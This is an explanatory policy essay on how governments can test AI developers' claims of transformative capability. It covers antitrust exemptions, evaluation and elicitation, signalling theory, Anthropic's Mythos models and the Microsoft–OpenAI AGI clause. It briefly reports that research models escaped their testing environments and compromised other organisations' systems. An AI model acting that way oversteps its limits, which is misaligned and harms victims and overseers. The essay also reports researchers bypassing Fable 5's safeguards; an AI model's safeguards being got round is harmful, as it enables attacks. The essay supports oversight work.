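# How governments can check an AI developer's claim of transformative capability

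## What developers claim and what they ask governments for

Developers, the companies that build advanced AI systems, regularly tell governments that their technology can do something transformative, or will soon be able to. They often accompany the claim with a request for relief from a rule, public money, or permission to keep evidence secret. Officials then have to judge a technical claim from a company that holds most of the evidence and benefits if the government believes it.

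OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, made such a request in public on 13 March 2025. It sent fifteen pages of proposals to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, which was gathering advice for a national AI Action Plan. In the covering letter OpenAI (2025) described an American AI sector approaching artificial general intelligence (roughly, a system that can do most of the intellectual work people do) and a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030". It then asked for help in five areas:

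- State law: a voluntary partnership with the federal government, under the Commerce Department, whose members would get liability protection, including protection from state rules on the security of the most advanced models. Members would also get easier routes to government contracts, classified intelligence about threats, and strong protection for whatever information they shared.
- Exports: more countries in the group with the freest access to American AI chips, no national caps on computing power for that group, and coordinated bans on Chinese AI infrastructure such as Huawei chips.
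- Copyright: government backing for the view that training on copyrighted works is fair use, intervention in lawsuits where needed, pressure on other countries not to impose their own rules on American firms, and more access to government data.
- Infrastructure: a sovereign wealth fund, government purchase commitments and guarantees, tax credits and loans; a law to speed up power lines; zones with faster permits and exclusions from environmental review; worker training; and priority orders for turbines and transformers under the Defense Production Act.
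- Government use: a faster security approval for AI tools, with a possible temporary waiver during trials, quicker purchasing, quicker clearances for developers' facilities, and federal money for custom national security models and the computing power to run them.

A few items cut the other way. OpenAI proposed, for instance, that the state require AI companies to give computing power to public universities.

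The evidence for the opening claim was thin by comparison. OpenAI did not define artificial general intelligence, and it marked the document as free of confidential information, so the science office received nothing about unreleased systems that it could examine. OpenAI instead offered three "scaling principles". According to one of them, a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it, so if ten times the resources produce one step in intelligence, a hundred times produce two. That alone would be a poor argument for public money, since each step takes more resources than the last. OpenAI added that social and economic value grows faster than exponentially as intelligence increases. If so, value would eventually outgrow any fixed power of spending, and almost any outlay would look cheap. The principle about resources has some empirical support,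 since researchers have measured scaling laws over many orders of magnitude, but they mostly measured a model's error in predicting text, which OpenAI interprets as a measure of intelligence. The case for spending depends on the claim about value, which has much less support and which OpenAI introduced with the words "We believe".

The other two principles concerned falling prices and the speed at which computers overtake people on standard tests. All three describe a trend, but officials cannot use them to determine how far along that trend the technology is.

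### What a transformative capability can be

An AI system's capability is transformative if it could change an economy, a military balance or the pace of science. "Approaching general intelligence" is among the vaguest claims a developer can make about such a capability. Other claims are narrower, and some can be checked much more fully than others.

Some developers' claims concern the automation of AI research. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has written about "recursive self-improvement", which it defines by a system that can design and develop its own successor with full autonomy (quoted in Felstead, 2026, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*). In the same essay, Anthropic said that AI had not reached that point but was accelerating AI development at an alarming pace. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was more concrete in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, where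 he wrote that models could hardly produce one sensible line of code four years earlier and now write most of the code at the big AI companies. Officials should distinguish these claims, because a company whose models write most of its code may still depend on people to decide which experiments are worth running. In that case, the share of code written by models is a poor measure of how much faster the research goes.

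Another claim is that a model can break into hardened networks, whose administrators have closed the known holes and limited what an intruder can reach. The evidence for this includes real events as well as test scores. In 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that research models had got beyond their intended testing environments and compromised other organisations' systems, as Holz recounts in *Who checks what AI can do?*, published in *Science*. Holz credits the companies for reporting this, but adds that nobody outside them could have discovered, reproduced or verified it. The disclosures are fairly strong evidence that the models can intrude on live systems, since no company gains much from admitting it. They are weaker evidence about hardened networks, because a break-in shows little about that ability unless we know how well the victim was defended.

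Claims to solve major scientific problems vary the most in how easily they can be checked. If a developer announces a proof of an open conjecture, mathematicians or proof-checking software can verify it without relying on the developer's word. But Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, a forecast that no test of a present model can confirm.

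### Exemption, funding and secrecy

Developers ask governments for three kinds of things in return: exemption from a rule, public funding or support, and secrecy. OpenAI's submission included all three.

The exemption in dispute during 2026 concerned competition law. American antitrust law restricts agreements between rivals to hold back what they sell, and an agreement among AI companies to delay their next models could look like one. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down* that Amodei wanted outside evaluators together with an antitrust waiver so that companies could coordinate on safety. Later in September, plaintiffs sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, alleging that the four had coordinated to slow AI development, possibly at the expense of paying subscribers, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI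 and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). An exemption would greatly help a defendant in such a case.

Congress already had draft texts, including the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), which Representative Bob Latta of Ohio wrote in June. It would shield companies from antitrust liability when they exchange information or assistance about a defined AI security risk. It would also shield them when they do so to coordinate delaying or limiting the release, training or testing of AI, provided they first send the Attorney General and the Federal Trade Commission written notice of the risk and the planned restriction. The defined risks include substantial help with biological or cyber weapons, the loss of human ability to oversee or shut down a system, and AI that autonomously improves AI in a way that creates a reasonable risk of such harms.

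Companies could therefore use the exemption by claiming a capability, and the amendment does not require anyone to test that claim. They would describe the risk, send the notice and go ahead without needing any agency's approval. If sued, they would have to prove that they acted in good faith and solely for security, so a company that was honestly mistaken about its model could still be exempt. The Attorney General or the Commission could ask a court to stop companies that act in bad faith or restrain competition unreasonably. The amendment explicitly bars price-fixing and market allocation under its clause on sharing information, but not under its clause on coordinated delay.

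In July Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks introduced a similar bill, the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026). It would cover agreements to delay as well as exchanges of information, and notice would go only to the Justice Department. One provision does address the substance of a risk claim, by letting the Attorney General obtain an injunction by showing that the companies' conduct would probably increase AI security risks overall. *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (Office of Sen. Jim Banks, 2026) presented the bill mainly as a defence against Chinese espionage, included an endorsement from a Google vice president, and did not list the power to agree on a delay among the key provisions. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators had also secured a narrow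 exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in the year.

Opponents doubt the motive, the need, or both. Hanley and Rao call the developers' request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026). The Trump administration called a bid for a broader exemption "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to keep competitors out (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Contributors to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) debated whether existing law is already enough to distinguish genuine safety cooperation from collusion, which would make an exemption unnecessary.

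Developers use similar arguments to seek exemptions from other rules. OpenAI argued that the AI race would be "effectively over" if Chinese developers had unfettered access to data and American ones lacked fair use. It also suggested a national security waiver from environmental review for AI infrastructure. The case for each exemption depends on how capable the technology is. A waiver is much easier to justify for a technology about to decide a contest between great powers than for a useful office product.

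Funding can mean a contract, such as one for OpenAI's proposed custom models for nuclear and intelligence work, but some forms of support cost the government nothing at first. In a purchase commitment, the government promises to buy computing power from a data centre that hasn't been built yet. In a loan guarantee, it promises to repay lenders if the borrower cannot. The risk of both depends on whether the developer's claim is right. If the capability arrives and customers want it, the government may never have to pay out on the guarantee, but if it does not arrive, taxpayers cover part of the loss. A priority order under the Defense Production Act moves data centres ahead of other buyers of turbines and transformers, who then have to wait longer.

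Secrecy is the easiest of the three to overlook because it often comes as part of something else. The House amendment would shield the companies' notices from freedom-of-information requests and require agencies to withhold them, so the public could not read the claim on which the exemption rested. Developers also withhold evidence on their own initiative. Amodei's September essay refers readers to Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, which is public in redacted form. A developer may also restrict the release of the model itself, as OpenAI did in February 2019 when it held back the full version of GPT-2, an early text generator, for fear of misuse. It released the full version that November. There can be good reasons to withhold a model or document that would help an attacker, but fewer outsiders can then find out whether the model does what its developer says.

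### How developers build and test a model

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. It consists of a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. In the first stage of training, a program repeatedly adjusts the weights so that the model gets better at predicting what comes next in enormous amounts of text and other data. This takes large clusters of specialised chips weeks or months. In later stages, the developer trains the model to follow instructions and solve problems, for example by rewarding answers that pass a check. Finally, engineers connect the model to tools such as a web browser or a command line so that it can carry out tasks with many steps.

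Developers do not write a model's abilities into it line by line, so even they have to find out what it can do. Techniques for examining a model's inner workings are not yet good enough to verify its abilities reliably to another party, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*. Most checking therefore looks at behaviour. A capability evaluation is a structured test, usually a set of tasks with a scoring rule. To test hacking, an evaluator might build a simulated company network, hide a file in it, and count how often the model retrieves the file.

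The count depends heavily on elicitation, the effort that goes into getting the model's best performance. An evaluator can write clearer instructions, supply better tools, allow more computing time, train the model further on similar tasks or let it try again. For example, if a model gets into the network on 10 per cent of attempts, and the attempts are independent, its chance of getting in at least once in ten attempts is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent. A developer could truthfully report either figure, and an official who sees only one cannot tell how much the choice of test affected it.

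People can also draw claims from a correct score that it does not support. *Validating Claims About AI*, a policy brief from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), gives the example of GPQA, a respected science benchmark (a standard test for comparing models) that people often cite for inflated claims about reasoning. The people who choose the tests also usually work under the same pressures as the people who build the models. Gasser et al. (2026), in *AI's Measurement Trap*, see this as a structural weakness in AI oversight, because competition and institutional incentives shape the measurements as well as the products. A developer's own results are therefore a starting point, but, as the UN Scientific Advisory Board says, they do not replace outside checks.

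Few organisations have the staff and equipment for such checks. In the United States the main government body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology in the Commerce Department. It grew out of the US AI Safety Institute, which OpenAI's 2025 submission suggested reimagining as the companies' "front door" to the federal government. Under that proposal the same office could have both tested models and arranged relief from state law, two jobs that sit awkwardly together. Taylor, who established CAISI and now runs an AI company, argues in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (2026) that the ability to verify must keep pace with the systems. Britain has the AI Security Institute, a government body founded in 2023 that tests models for dangerous abilities such as hacking. METR, a nonprofit in California, is best known for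 measuring the length of the tasks an AI system can complete, based on how long they take skilled humans. All three are evaluators, meaning people or bodies outside the developer who test its systems or examine its evidence. Their access varies from case to case, as does whether anyone can compel a developer to grant it.

### Two ways to be wrong

A government that believes a false claim may let rivals coordinate for no good reason, guarantee loans for data centres without customers, or keep secret the evidence that would have exposed the mistake. Refusing every request protects against this error, but not against dismissing a true claim. A government that does that will not strengthen its networks or prepare for the economic effects, and will leave decisions about a powerful system to the company that owns it.

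Officials with long experience of technology companies tend to worry more about the first mistake, and the sums and favours in OpenAI's list give them reason to. But by late 2026 the second mistake is at least as easy to make. A reader of the 2025 submission could reasonably have treated autonomous break-ins as speculation, yet within about eighteen months three developers had reported that their own research models had broken into other organisations' systems. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that AI had been advancing "drastically fast" since roughly that summer. He has an interest in the matter, as Hanley and Rao would point out. Their charge may be correct, but it isn't evidence about the models, since a company can use a real capability as a pretext.

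Old evidence also leads agencies to underestimate AI models. OpenAI reported in 2025 that computers typically overtook people on a new benchmark within one to two years, where it had once taken twenty. In the same document, it complained that federal security approval for an AI tool took twelve to eighteen months. On those figures, a test that every model fails when an agency begins its review may be passed by some models before the review ends. An agency that relied on the old result would then reject a claim that had since become true.

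## Working out whether the developer gains by overstating or understating

Officials can guard against both mistakes more easily if they know whether a developer is likely to overstate or understate its system's abilities. They can often work this out before testing anything, by asking what the developer would gain or lose if each of its audiences believed the claim. A developer with an interest in exaggerating may still be telling the truth, so knowing its incentives cannot replace tests. But it helps officials decide how far to rely on the developer's word and which error to look for.

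### Who rewards a strong claim and who rewards a weak one

Detailed news about a new product can impress shareholders but also help competitors, as Darrough (1993) pointed out, so a firm in any industry has to weigh one effect against the other. An AI developer has more audiences than most firms, because a government can be its customer, its funder and its regulator.

| Audience | What it can give or impose | Claim that usually pays |
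|---|---|---|
| Investors | Money at a higher valuation | Strong |
| Customers | Contracts | Strong on usefulness, weak on danger |
| Officials who grant funds or exemptions | Guarantees, contracts, relief from rules | Strong |
| A regulator whose duties start at a threshold | Tests, reports, delays | Weak, just under the threshold |
| Export-control officials | Loss of foreign customers and staff | Weak |
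| Rivals | Competition, imitation | Strong if it deters them, silence if it would help them copy |

The incentive in the regulator's row varies between developers. A developer gains a lot from a slightly lower score if its model sits near the threshold, but nothing if the model is far above it. Some developers may even welcome the duties, because a large company can profit from a rule that burdens its smaller rivals more. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that David Sacks, President Trump's former AI and crypto czar, accused Anthropic of such a strategy, which he called "regulatory capture". Whether or not Sacks was right, officials should not assume that every developer dreads regulation. If they do, they may mistake a strong claim for an admission against the developer's interest when the developer would be happy with the consequences.

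Officials can use rough figures to estimate which way the developer's incentive runs. A developer might want a loan guarantee worth $200 million to it. If officials accept that its model is transformative, it gets the guarantee but has to spend $30 million on testing and loses $50 million to a delayed release. It comes out $120 million ahead, so officials should look for exaggeration. If the guarantee were worth only $60 million, the same duties would leave the developer $20 million worse off, and officials should instead look for abilities it has played down.

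The developer's behaviour also depends on how closely it expects officials to look. In *Both Eyes Open*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023) modelled a market in which some AI companies take safety precautions only when they see that regulators have invested in good detection. They argue that real companies will probably learn to adjust in the same way. They studied safety rather than capability claims, but the reasoning carries over fairly well, because a developer that expects nobody to check has little reason to be careful about what it says.

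### When a bare claim tells officials nothing

Economists use "cheap talk" for statements that cost nothing to make, that the listener cannot verify and that do not bind the speaker. "Our model is approaching general intelligence" is a nearly pure example. The standard analysis is *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982). In its model, a sender who knows something the receiver does not sends a message. The receiver, who knows what the sender wants, then makes a decision that affects them both.

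Suppose officials think that one in five developers seeking a loan guarantee has the capability. If claiming the capability has no downside, all of the developers will claim it. Still only one in five of them will have it, so the officials will have learned nothing. If half of the developers without the capability were too honest to claim it, then out of 100 developers, 20 would make a true claim and 40 a false one. A claim would then raise the probability that a developer has the capability from one in five to one in three, which is still a poor basis for a loan guarantee.

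A developer's claim can be informative when its interests partly agree with the government's. Suppose a developer's strength is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100. Officials want to match security assistance to its true strength, since a stronger model is a better target for spies. The developer wants 10 points more assistance than that, but no more, because heavy security slows down its staff. Officials then cannot believe an exact figure, because every developer would inflate it, but they can believe a rough statement. If "modest" means 0 to 30 and "strong" means 30 to 100, officials will respond with the averages, 15 and 65. A developer at exactly 30 would like 40, which is equally far from both, so it does not care which word it uses. Developers below 30 prefer the response to "modest" and those above 30 prefer the response to "strong", so all of them tell the truth.

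Once the gap between what the two sides want reaches 25 points, nothing the developer says is informative. Crawford and Sobel showed that signalling becomes more informative as the parties' preferences become more similar. Officials can use this when they choose what to ask, because a developer has some reason to be honest about how much protection its model needs but almost none to be honest about how much money the model deserves.

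### What silence can mean

A developer can also hand over evidence that officials can check. Economists treat this case separately, and *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes their usual assumption that people can withhold information but cannot lie about it. Under that assumption, officials can learn a lot from a developer that shows them nothing.

Suppose again that developers are spread evenly from 0 to 100, but that each now wants officials to think it as strong as possible and can prove its strength for free. If only developers above 80 offered proof, officials would put the silent ones at 40, the average of 0 to 80. Every developer between 40 and 80 would then do better by proving its strength. Once they did, the average among the silent would fall to 20, and developers between 20 and 40 would have a reason to offer proof too. This continues until every developer above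 0 has a reason to prove its strength. Grossman and Milgrom both published versions of this "unravelling" result in 1981. In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) describes a salesman whose buyers expect anything he withholds to be unfavourable to the product. Harbaugh and To (2005) explain that even a mediocre seller has to disclose, or buyers will assume something worse.

The result depends heavily on free proof. Suppose instead that disclosure costs 20 points' worth of benefit. A developer of strength T that discloses ends up with T − 20. If everyone below T stays silent, officials put the silent at the average, T/2. The developer on the borderline is indifferent between the two:

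T − 20 = T/2, so T = 40.

A developer of strength 50 discloses because it keeps 30 after subtracting the cost of 20, more than the 20 it would get by staying silent. A developer of strength 30 would keep only 10, so it stays silent. When a developer is silent, officials know only that its strength is between 0 and 40, and they cannot tell a very weak model from a fairly good one. The threshold for disclosing is always twice the cost, so at a cost of 45 even a developer of strength 89 stays silent, and at 50 or more nobody discloses.

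An AI developer that discloses its capabilities uses staff time and risks leaking details of its methods or of a dangerous ability. The calculation assumes that this burden is the same for everyone, which critics often question, according to Smith in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*. In AI the burden probably grows with the model's strength, since rivals would pay more to learn how the best model works. The developers with the strongest models may therefore have the most reason not to disclose. Smith also describes a 1990 model by Wagenhofer in which an outsider may take an action that hurts the firm, and is more likely to do so after good news. A regulator that acts above a capability threshold is such an outsider. In some outcomes of Wagenhofer's model, only firms with middling news disclose it.

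Officials may also not know whether the developer has any evidence to withhold. If one developer in five has not run the relevant test, and officials cannot tell which, developers with poor results can pass as untested. If proof is free and strengths are spread from 0 to 100, the borderline below which developers withhold their results then rises from 0 to about 31. This is one reason to ask a developer for a list of the tests it has run rather than for its best results.

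Field evidence gives another reason for caution. *Silence is Safest* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) reports research finding that top business schools are the least likely to disclose their rankings and that the highest-rated restaurants do not disclose their hygiene ratings. Well-known restaurants presumably feel no need to prove that their kitchens are clean. A leading AI developer might likewise feel no need to prove its strength, though it can hardly rely on reputation when it asks for public money.

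This reasoning applies to developers that want to look strong. If a regulator's threshold makes it better to look weak, developers with weak models should hurry to prove it, and silence should suggest strength. But weakness is much harder to prove. Passing a sound test shows that a model has an ability, but a model that has the ability may still fail because of poor instructions or too few attempts. Officials can therefore reasonably demand proof from a developer that claims strength, while a developer that claims weakness can only show that it looked for the ability and didn't find it.

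### Speaking to two audiences at once

Farrell and Gibbons (1989), in *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences*, asked what happens when two listeners hear the same statement, which costs nothing to make and can't be verified. In one of their examples, a firm deals with bond-raters and a union. The firm always wants the raters to think it prosperous and the union to think it poor, so neither can believe what it tells them in private. When it makes one public statement to both, its incentive to overstate its prosperity to the raters works against its incentive to understate it to the union.

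However, having reasons both to overstate and to understate does not by itself make a developer's statement credible. Suppose a developer gains 10 if investors think its model is strong, but faces duties that cost it 8 if a regulator thinks so too. Even a developer with a weak model comes out 2 ahead by claiming strength, so every developer does, and the claim doesn't help anyone tell strong models from weak ones. If the duties cost 12, every developer claims weakness, which is just as uninformative.

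A public statement becomes informative when the gains and losses from making it differ between developers who tell the truth and developers who lie. Suppose investors' confidence is worth 10 to a developer with a strong model but only 6 to one with a weak model, perhaps because customers soon notice and the money stops coming in. If the duties cost 8, the strong developer gains 2 by claiming strength and the weak developer would lose 2. Each does best by telling the truth in public, even though each would have lied to one of the two audiences in private. Farrell and Gibbons call this mutual discipline.

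A second audience can also discourage honesty. A developer might tell a security agency the truth in private because it wants suitable protection, but exaggerate if investors were listening. Similarly, treaty negotiators who speak in public may only posture. Officials therefore need both public and private statements, since the public ones are not always better evidence.

Officials can also learn from where a developer chooses to speak. In some versions of the model, a speaker who prefers not to reveal what it knows avoids public statements that people could believe, but may be willing to talk in private, where its statements carry no information. A developer that briefs ministers enthusiastically but will not repeat the claim to its investors may have a sound security reason, but officials should ask why.

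The theory has some experimental support. In *Cheap Talk with Multiple Audiences*, Battaglini and Makarov tested a version of the game in a laboratory. They found that people conveyed more information when the payoffs made honesty possible in theory, and that adding a second audience changed what the sender told the first. Unlike a developer, the players had no share price or lawyers to consider. The original theory also deliberately leaves out reputation, so a developer that deals with the same agency every year has more reason to be honest than these calculations imply.

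### Anthropic's claims about Mythos

In 2026 Anthropic made a claim that reached most of the audiences in the table within three months. On 7 April it announced a model called Claude Mythos Preview. Platformer's *Why Anthropic's new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* recounts that a leaked blog post had already revealed the model's existence. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) described AI that could outdo all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. The model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

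Anthropic withheld the model from the general public and formed a consortium, Project Glasswing, with eleven launch partners including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase. It also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. The claim brought Anthropic wide attention and close ties with some of the largest technology buyers in the world. Anthropic also provided some evidence for it. Partners could try the model themselves, and Anthropic published details of some flaws that programmers had already repaired. For many of the other flaws it published a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a document, which allows the author to release the document later and prove that it existed on the earlier date. In terms of the disclosure model, a hash makes offering proof less harmful because it gives attackers nothing to use, but outsiders cannot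 judge the flaw until the document appears.

Madhavi Singh's ProMarket article *The Antitrust Risks of Anthropic's Project Glasswing* argued that the consortium might violate Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against agreements that restrain trade. Members exchange technical information, which can be unlawful even if they never discuss prices. They can also secure their products before competitors get access to the model. Google can repair its browser while other browser makers wait, and the security firm CrowdStrike gets a tool that its smaller rivals lack. Singh found it unclear how Anthropic had chosen the members, since OpenAI, Meta and Oracle were missing. She also cited OpenAI's warnings about GPT-2 as a case of "crying wolf".

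Singh's point about information-sharing seems stronger than the one about exclusion. American law generally lets a single company choose its customers, so a case about exclusion would probably need evidence that the members agreed among themselves to keep others out. Singh proposed that the companies seek a business review letter, in which the Justice Department says whether it intends to challenge a planned arrangement. The department issued such letters quickly for medical suppliers during the COVID-19 pandemic. During the review, it could ask whether the security risk justifies the restriction, and it could limit what members exchange and how long they have exclusive access. Anthropic would then have to defend its claim to officials with no stake in the model's success.

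The disadvantages for Anthropic followed in June. On 9 June it released two versions of a newer model: Fable 5, with strong safeguards, for general use, and Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, for trusted partners. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to bar all foreign nationals from both, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used it to identify software flaws. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. The government let some American organisations back onto Mythos 5 on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June, and general access to Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

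The order came in the same month that Anthropic confidentially filed for a stock market listing, after a funding round that valued it at $965 billion. Kahn suggested that the order could make investors less enthusiastic. Some observers thought Anthropic had brought the order on itself. Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher, said that if a company keeps describing its product as a munition, "eventually a government takes you at your word".

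### Whether the costs make the claim more believable

Anthropic's loss is evidence that its claim was true only if Anthropic expected the loss, since an unexpected loss could not have deterred it from making a false claim. There is reason to doubt that it did. Anthropic made the main claim two months before the order, under an administration that had loudly rejected export restrictions on AI models. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* called the order's breadth unprecedented.

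The cost would also have to be higher for a developer that exaggerates, but export controls may cost that developer less. If its model is weaker than advertised, it can show that the model is harmless and perhaps get the controls lifted early. Suppose a strong claim brings either developer 10 in investment, while controls cost the strong developer 8 and the exaggerator 4. Both will make the claim, because the strong developer gains 2 and the exaggerator gains 6.

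It is also unclear what the government based its decision on. It published neither the order nor its reasons, and Just Security could not establish why the government had singled out Anthropic. Some observers suspected a political motive, because Trump had told federal agencies in February to stop using Anthropic's models after a contract dispute with the Pentagon. But the government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). That request fits a general worry about security better than a grudge against one company. Even so, the order shows at most that officials were worried about the model, and their worry may have rested partly on Anthropic's own description of it.

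Costs that a developer chooses to bear, which economists call "burning money", are better evidence. *On Cheap Talk and Burned Money* (Kartik, 2005) says that Austen-Smith and Banks studied in 2000 how burning money can make outcomes possible that cheap talk alone does not allow. Anthropic gave up general sales of Mythos Preview, pledged up to $100 million in usage credits and donated $4 million to open-source security organisations. The donation is about 0.0004 per cent of the valuation that Kahn reported. Credits cost a developer less than their face value and can win customers, who would later pay Anthropic $25 for each million tokens (fragments of words) they sent to the model and $125 for each million it produced. The lost sales were probably the largest sacrifice, though a developer that lacks the chips to serve the public gives up less by withholding a model.

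Since June, developers have known that a government may restrict a model they describe as dangerous. That risk deters such a claim only if the expected cost of controls exceeds the claim's value. If controls would cost a developer 40 but it thinks they have a one in ten chance of being imposed, the expected cost is 4, so a claim worth 10 to its investors remains attractive whether or not it is true.

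### Comparing what the developer has told each audience

Officials can start by collecting the developer's statements about the same capability to investors, customers, regulators, courts and the public. They can look in the share prospectus, sales material, risk reports, court filings, job advertisements and any notice the developer has sent to claim an exemption. Some of these may be confidential, but another agency may already hold them. For instance, a company that files confidentially for an American listing sends its draft to the securities regulator.

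For each statement the developer makes, governments should record the date, the audience, the exact words, and what the developer stood to gain or lose. They should also record the model version, safeguards and task it referred to. The original wording matters because claims grow as people repeat them. Anthropic wrote that it had used Mythos Preview to find thousands of flaws "over the past few weeks", but Singh wrote that the model found thousands in a single day.

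Anthropic's statements show why the version and the task matter. In April it stressed that Mythos Preview was exceptional. On 12 June, the day of the order, it stressed in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the demonstrated ability was ordinary, since the flaws were minor and already known, and other public models could find them too. On 30 June it wrote that Mythos 5 could find and exploit flaws more effectively than any other model, and that Fable 5 had "no such unique offensive capabilities". All of these statements can be true, though they would seem contradictory to an official who treated them all as claims about "cyber ability". The strong statements concern a model with few safeguards, the remark about Fable 5 concerns the same underlying model behind filters that block dangerous requests, and the 12 June statement concerns one technique for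 getting past those filters.

Each statement suited Anthropic's interest at the time, so none should count for much on its own, but officials can check some of them without Anthropic's help. Anthropic reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could identify the same flaws that Fable 5 had in Amazon's report, and that every model it tested could reproduce the one demonstration of an attack. Anthropic doesn't control GPT-5.5 or Kimi K2.7, so a government laboratory with Amazon's report could run the same tasks on both and see whether the ability was ordinary.

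If a developer has told investors that a model can do a task and told a regulator that the same version cannot, officials should ask for a written explanation before spending money on tests. They should give extra weight to statements that went against the developer's interest, after checking that they did. Consistent statements are only mildly reassuring, because a careful legal department can make exaggerated claims consistent just as easily as accurate ones.

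Officials can also ask the developer to put its central claim in one signed statement, addressed to the regulator and included in what it gives investors, with sensitive methods kept in a confidential annex. If the developer has told officials that its model will transform the economy but won't say so where investors could sue over it, officials have good reason to discount the claim.

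## Turning the claim into something that can be tested

Even a signed claim is of little use to officials unless some possible result would show it to be false. No result could disprove "Our model is approaching general intelligence," because the developer and its critics can each interpret the same model in the way that suits them. Microsoft and OpenAI had this problem for almost seven years, while their contract depended on whether OpenAI had built artificial general intelligence (AGI).

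### The AGI clause between Microsoft and OpenAI

In 2019 Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI and supplied computing infrastructure in return for access to OpenAI's technology (The Daily Star, *OpenAI’s AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract*). OpenAI announced that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft, whose commercial rights would lapse once OpenAI achieved AGI (Willison, 2026, *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*). Their contract became public in 2026 as an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. It defined AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work" (*Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed*, 2026).

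Two people could apply this definition honestly and reach opposite verdicts. If office work made up 40 per cent of jobs and 60 per cent of wages, a system that outperformed people at all office work but could not do physical work would meet the definition when we count wages and fail it when we count jobs. The definition also doesn't specify whether the system must beat the average worker or the best one, or how much supervision "highly autonomous" allows. *As OpenAI restructures, Microsoft locks in long-term gains* (Nolan, 2025) gives another public definition from OpenAI, which covered only cognitive tasks and required a system to do most of them at least as well as a person. The same office-work system would easily meet that definition.

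Until October 2025, OpenAI alone could decide whether it had reached AGI. It could have used a declaration to end or renegotiate Microsoft's rights, and nobody could have proved the declaration wrong. Nolan reports that Microsoft worried OpenAI would declare AGI prematurely by presenting one high-performing model as the milestone. Microsoft had invested about $13 billion by early 2023, and its planning documents from that time set a target return of $92 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026).

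The companies also tried a financial threshold. Under a 2023 agreement, described by the news site The Information and quoted by Willison, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. OpenAI was then making a loss and expected no annual profit until 2029, according to The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns*. Accountants can check profits, but profits don't measure capability. OpenAI could earn $100 billion from advertising on a modest model, or build a system that automates science and make no profit because it spent all the income on chips. The threshold mainly protected the investors, since Microsoft would lose its rights only once OpenAI was able to repay them. Someone would also still have had to judge a forecast, because the test was whether OpenAI's systems could generate the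 profits, not whether they already had.

In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI, which OpenAI would still make (OpenAI, 2025). Verification would have ended OpenAI's revenue-sharing agreement with Microsoft and Microsoft's rights to confidential research methods. Microsoft's exclusivity would also have lasted only until AGI. Microsoft would have kept rights to models and products through 2032, and a stake of roughly 27 per cent in OpenAI, worth about $135 billion. Nolan called the panel a win for Microsoft. But The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless* pointed out that the companies published no criteria and named no panel members, and OpenAI declined to give The Verge further details (*OpenAI has an AGI problem*).

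In February 2026 OpenAI (2026) and Microsoft jointly said that the contractual definition of AGI and the process were unchanged. On 27 April they announced new terms that replaced the AGI question with fixed dates and a payment cap. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft would run through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total cap, and Microsoft's licence would be non-exclusive and run through 2032. Willison took this to be the end of the AGI clause, as did Field (2026) in *Microsoft and OpenAI’s famed AGI agreement is dead*.

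Governments should copy the principle behind the panel, that a company should not be the only judge of a declaration it profits from. The fallback date is also worth copying. Under the October terms, Microsoft's rights to research methods would have ended in 2030 even if the panel had never met, so a dispute over the definition could not have extended them indefinitely. An exemption that depends on a capability can likewise lapse on a set date unless the developer has proved its claim by then.

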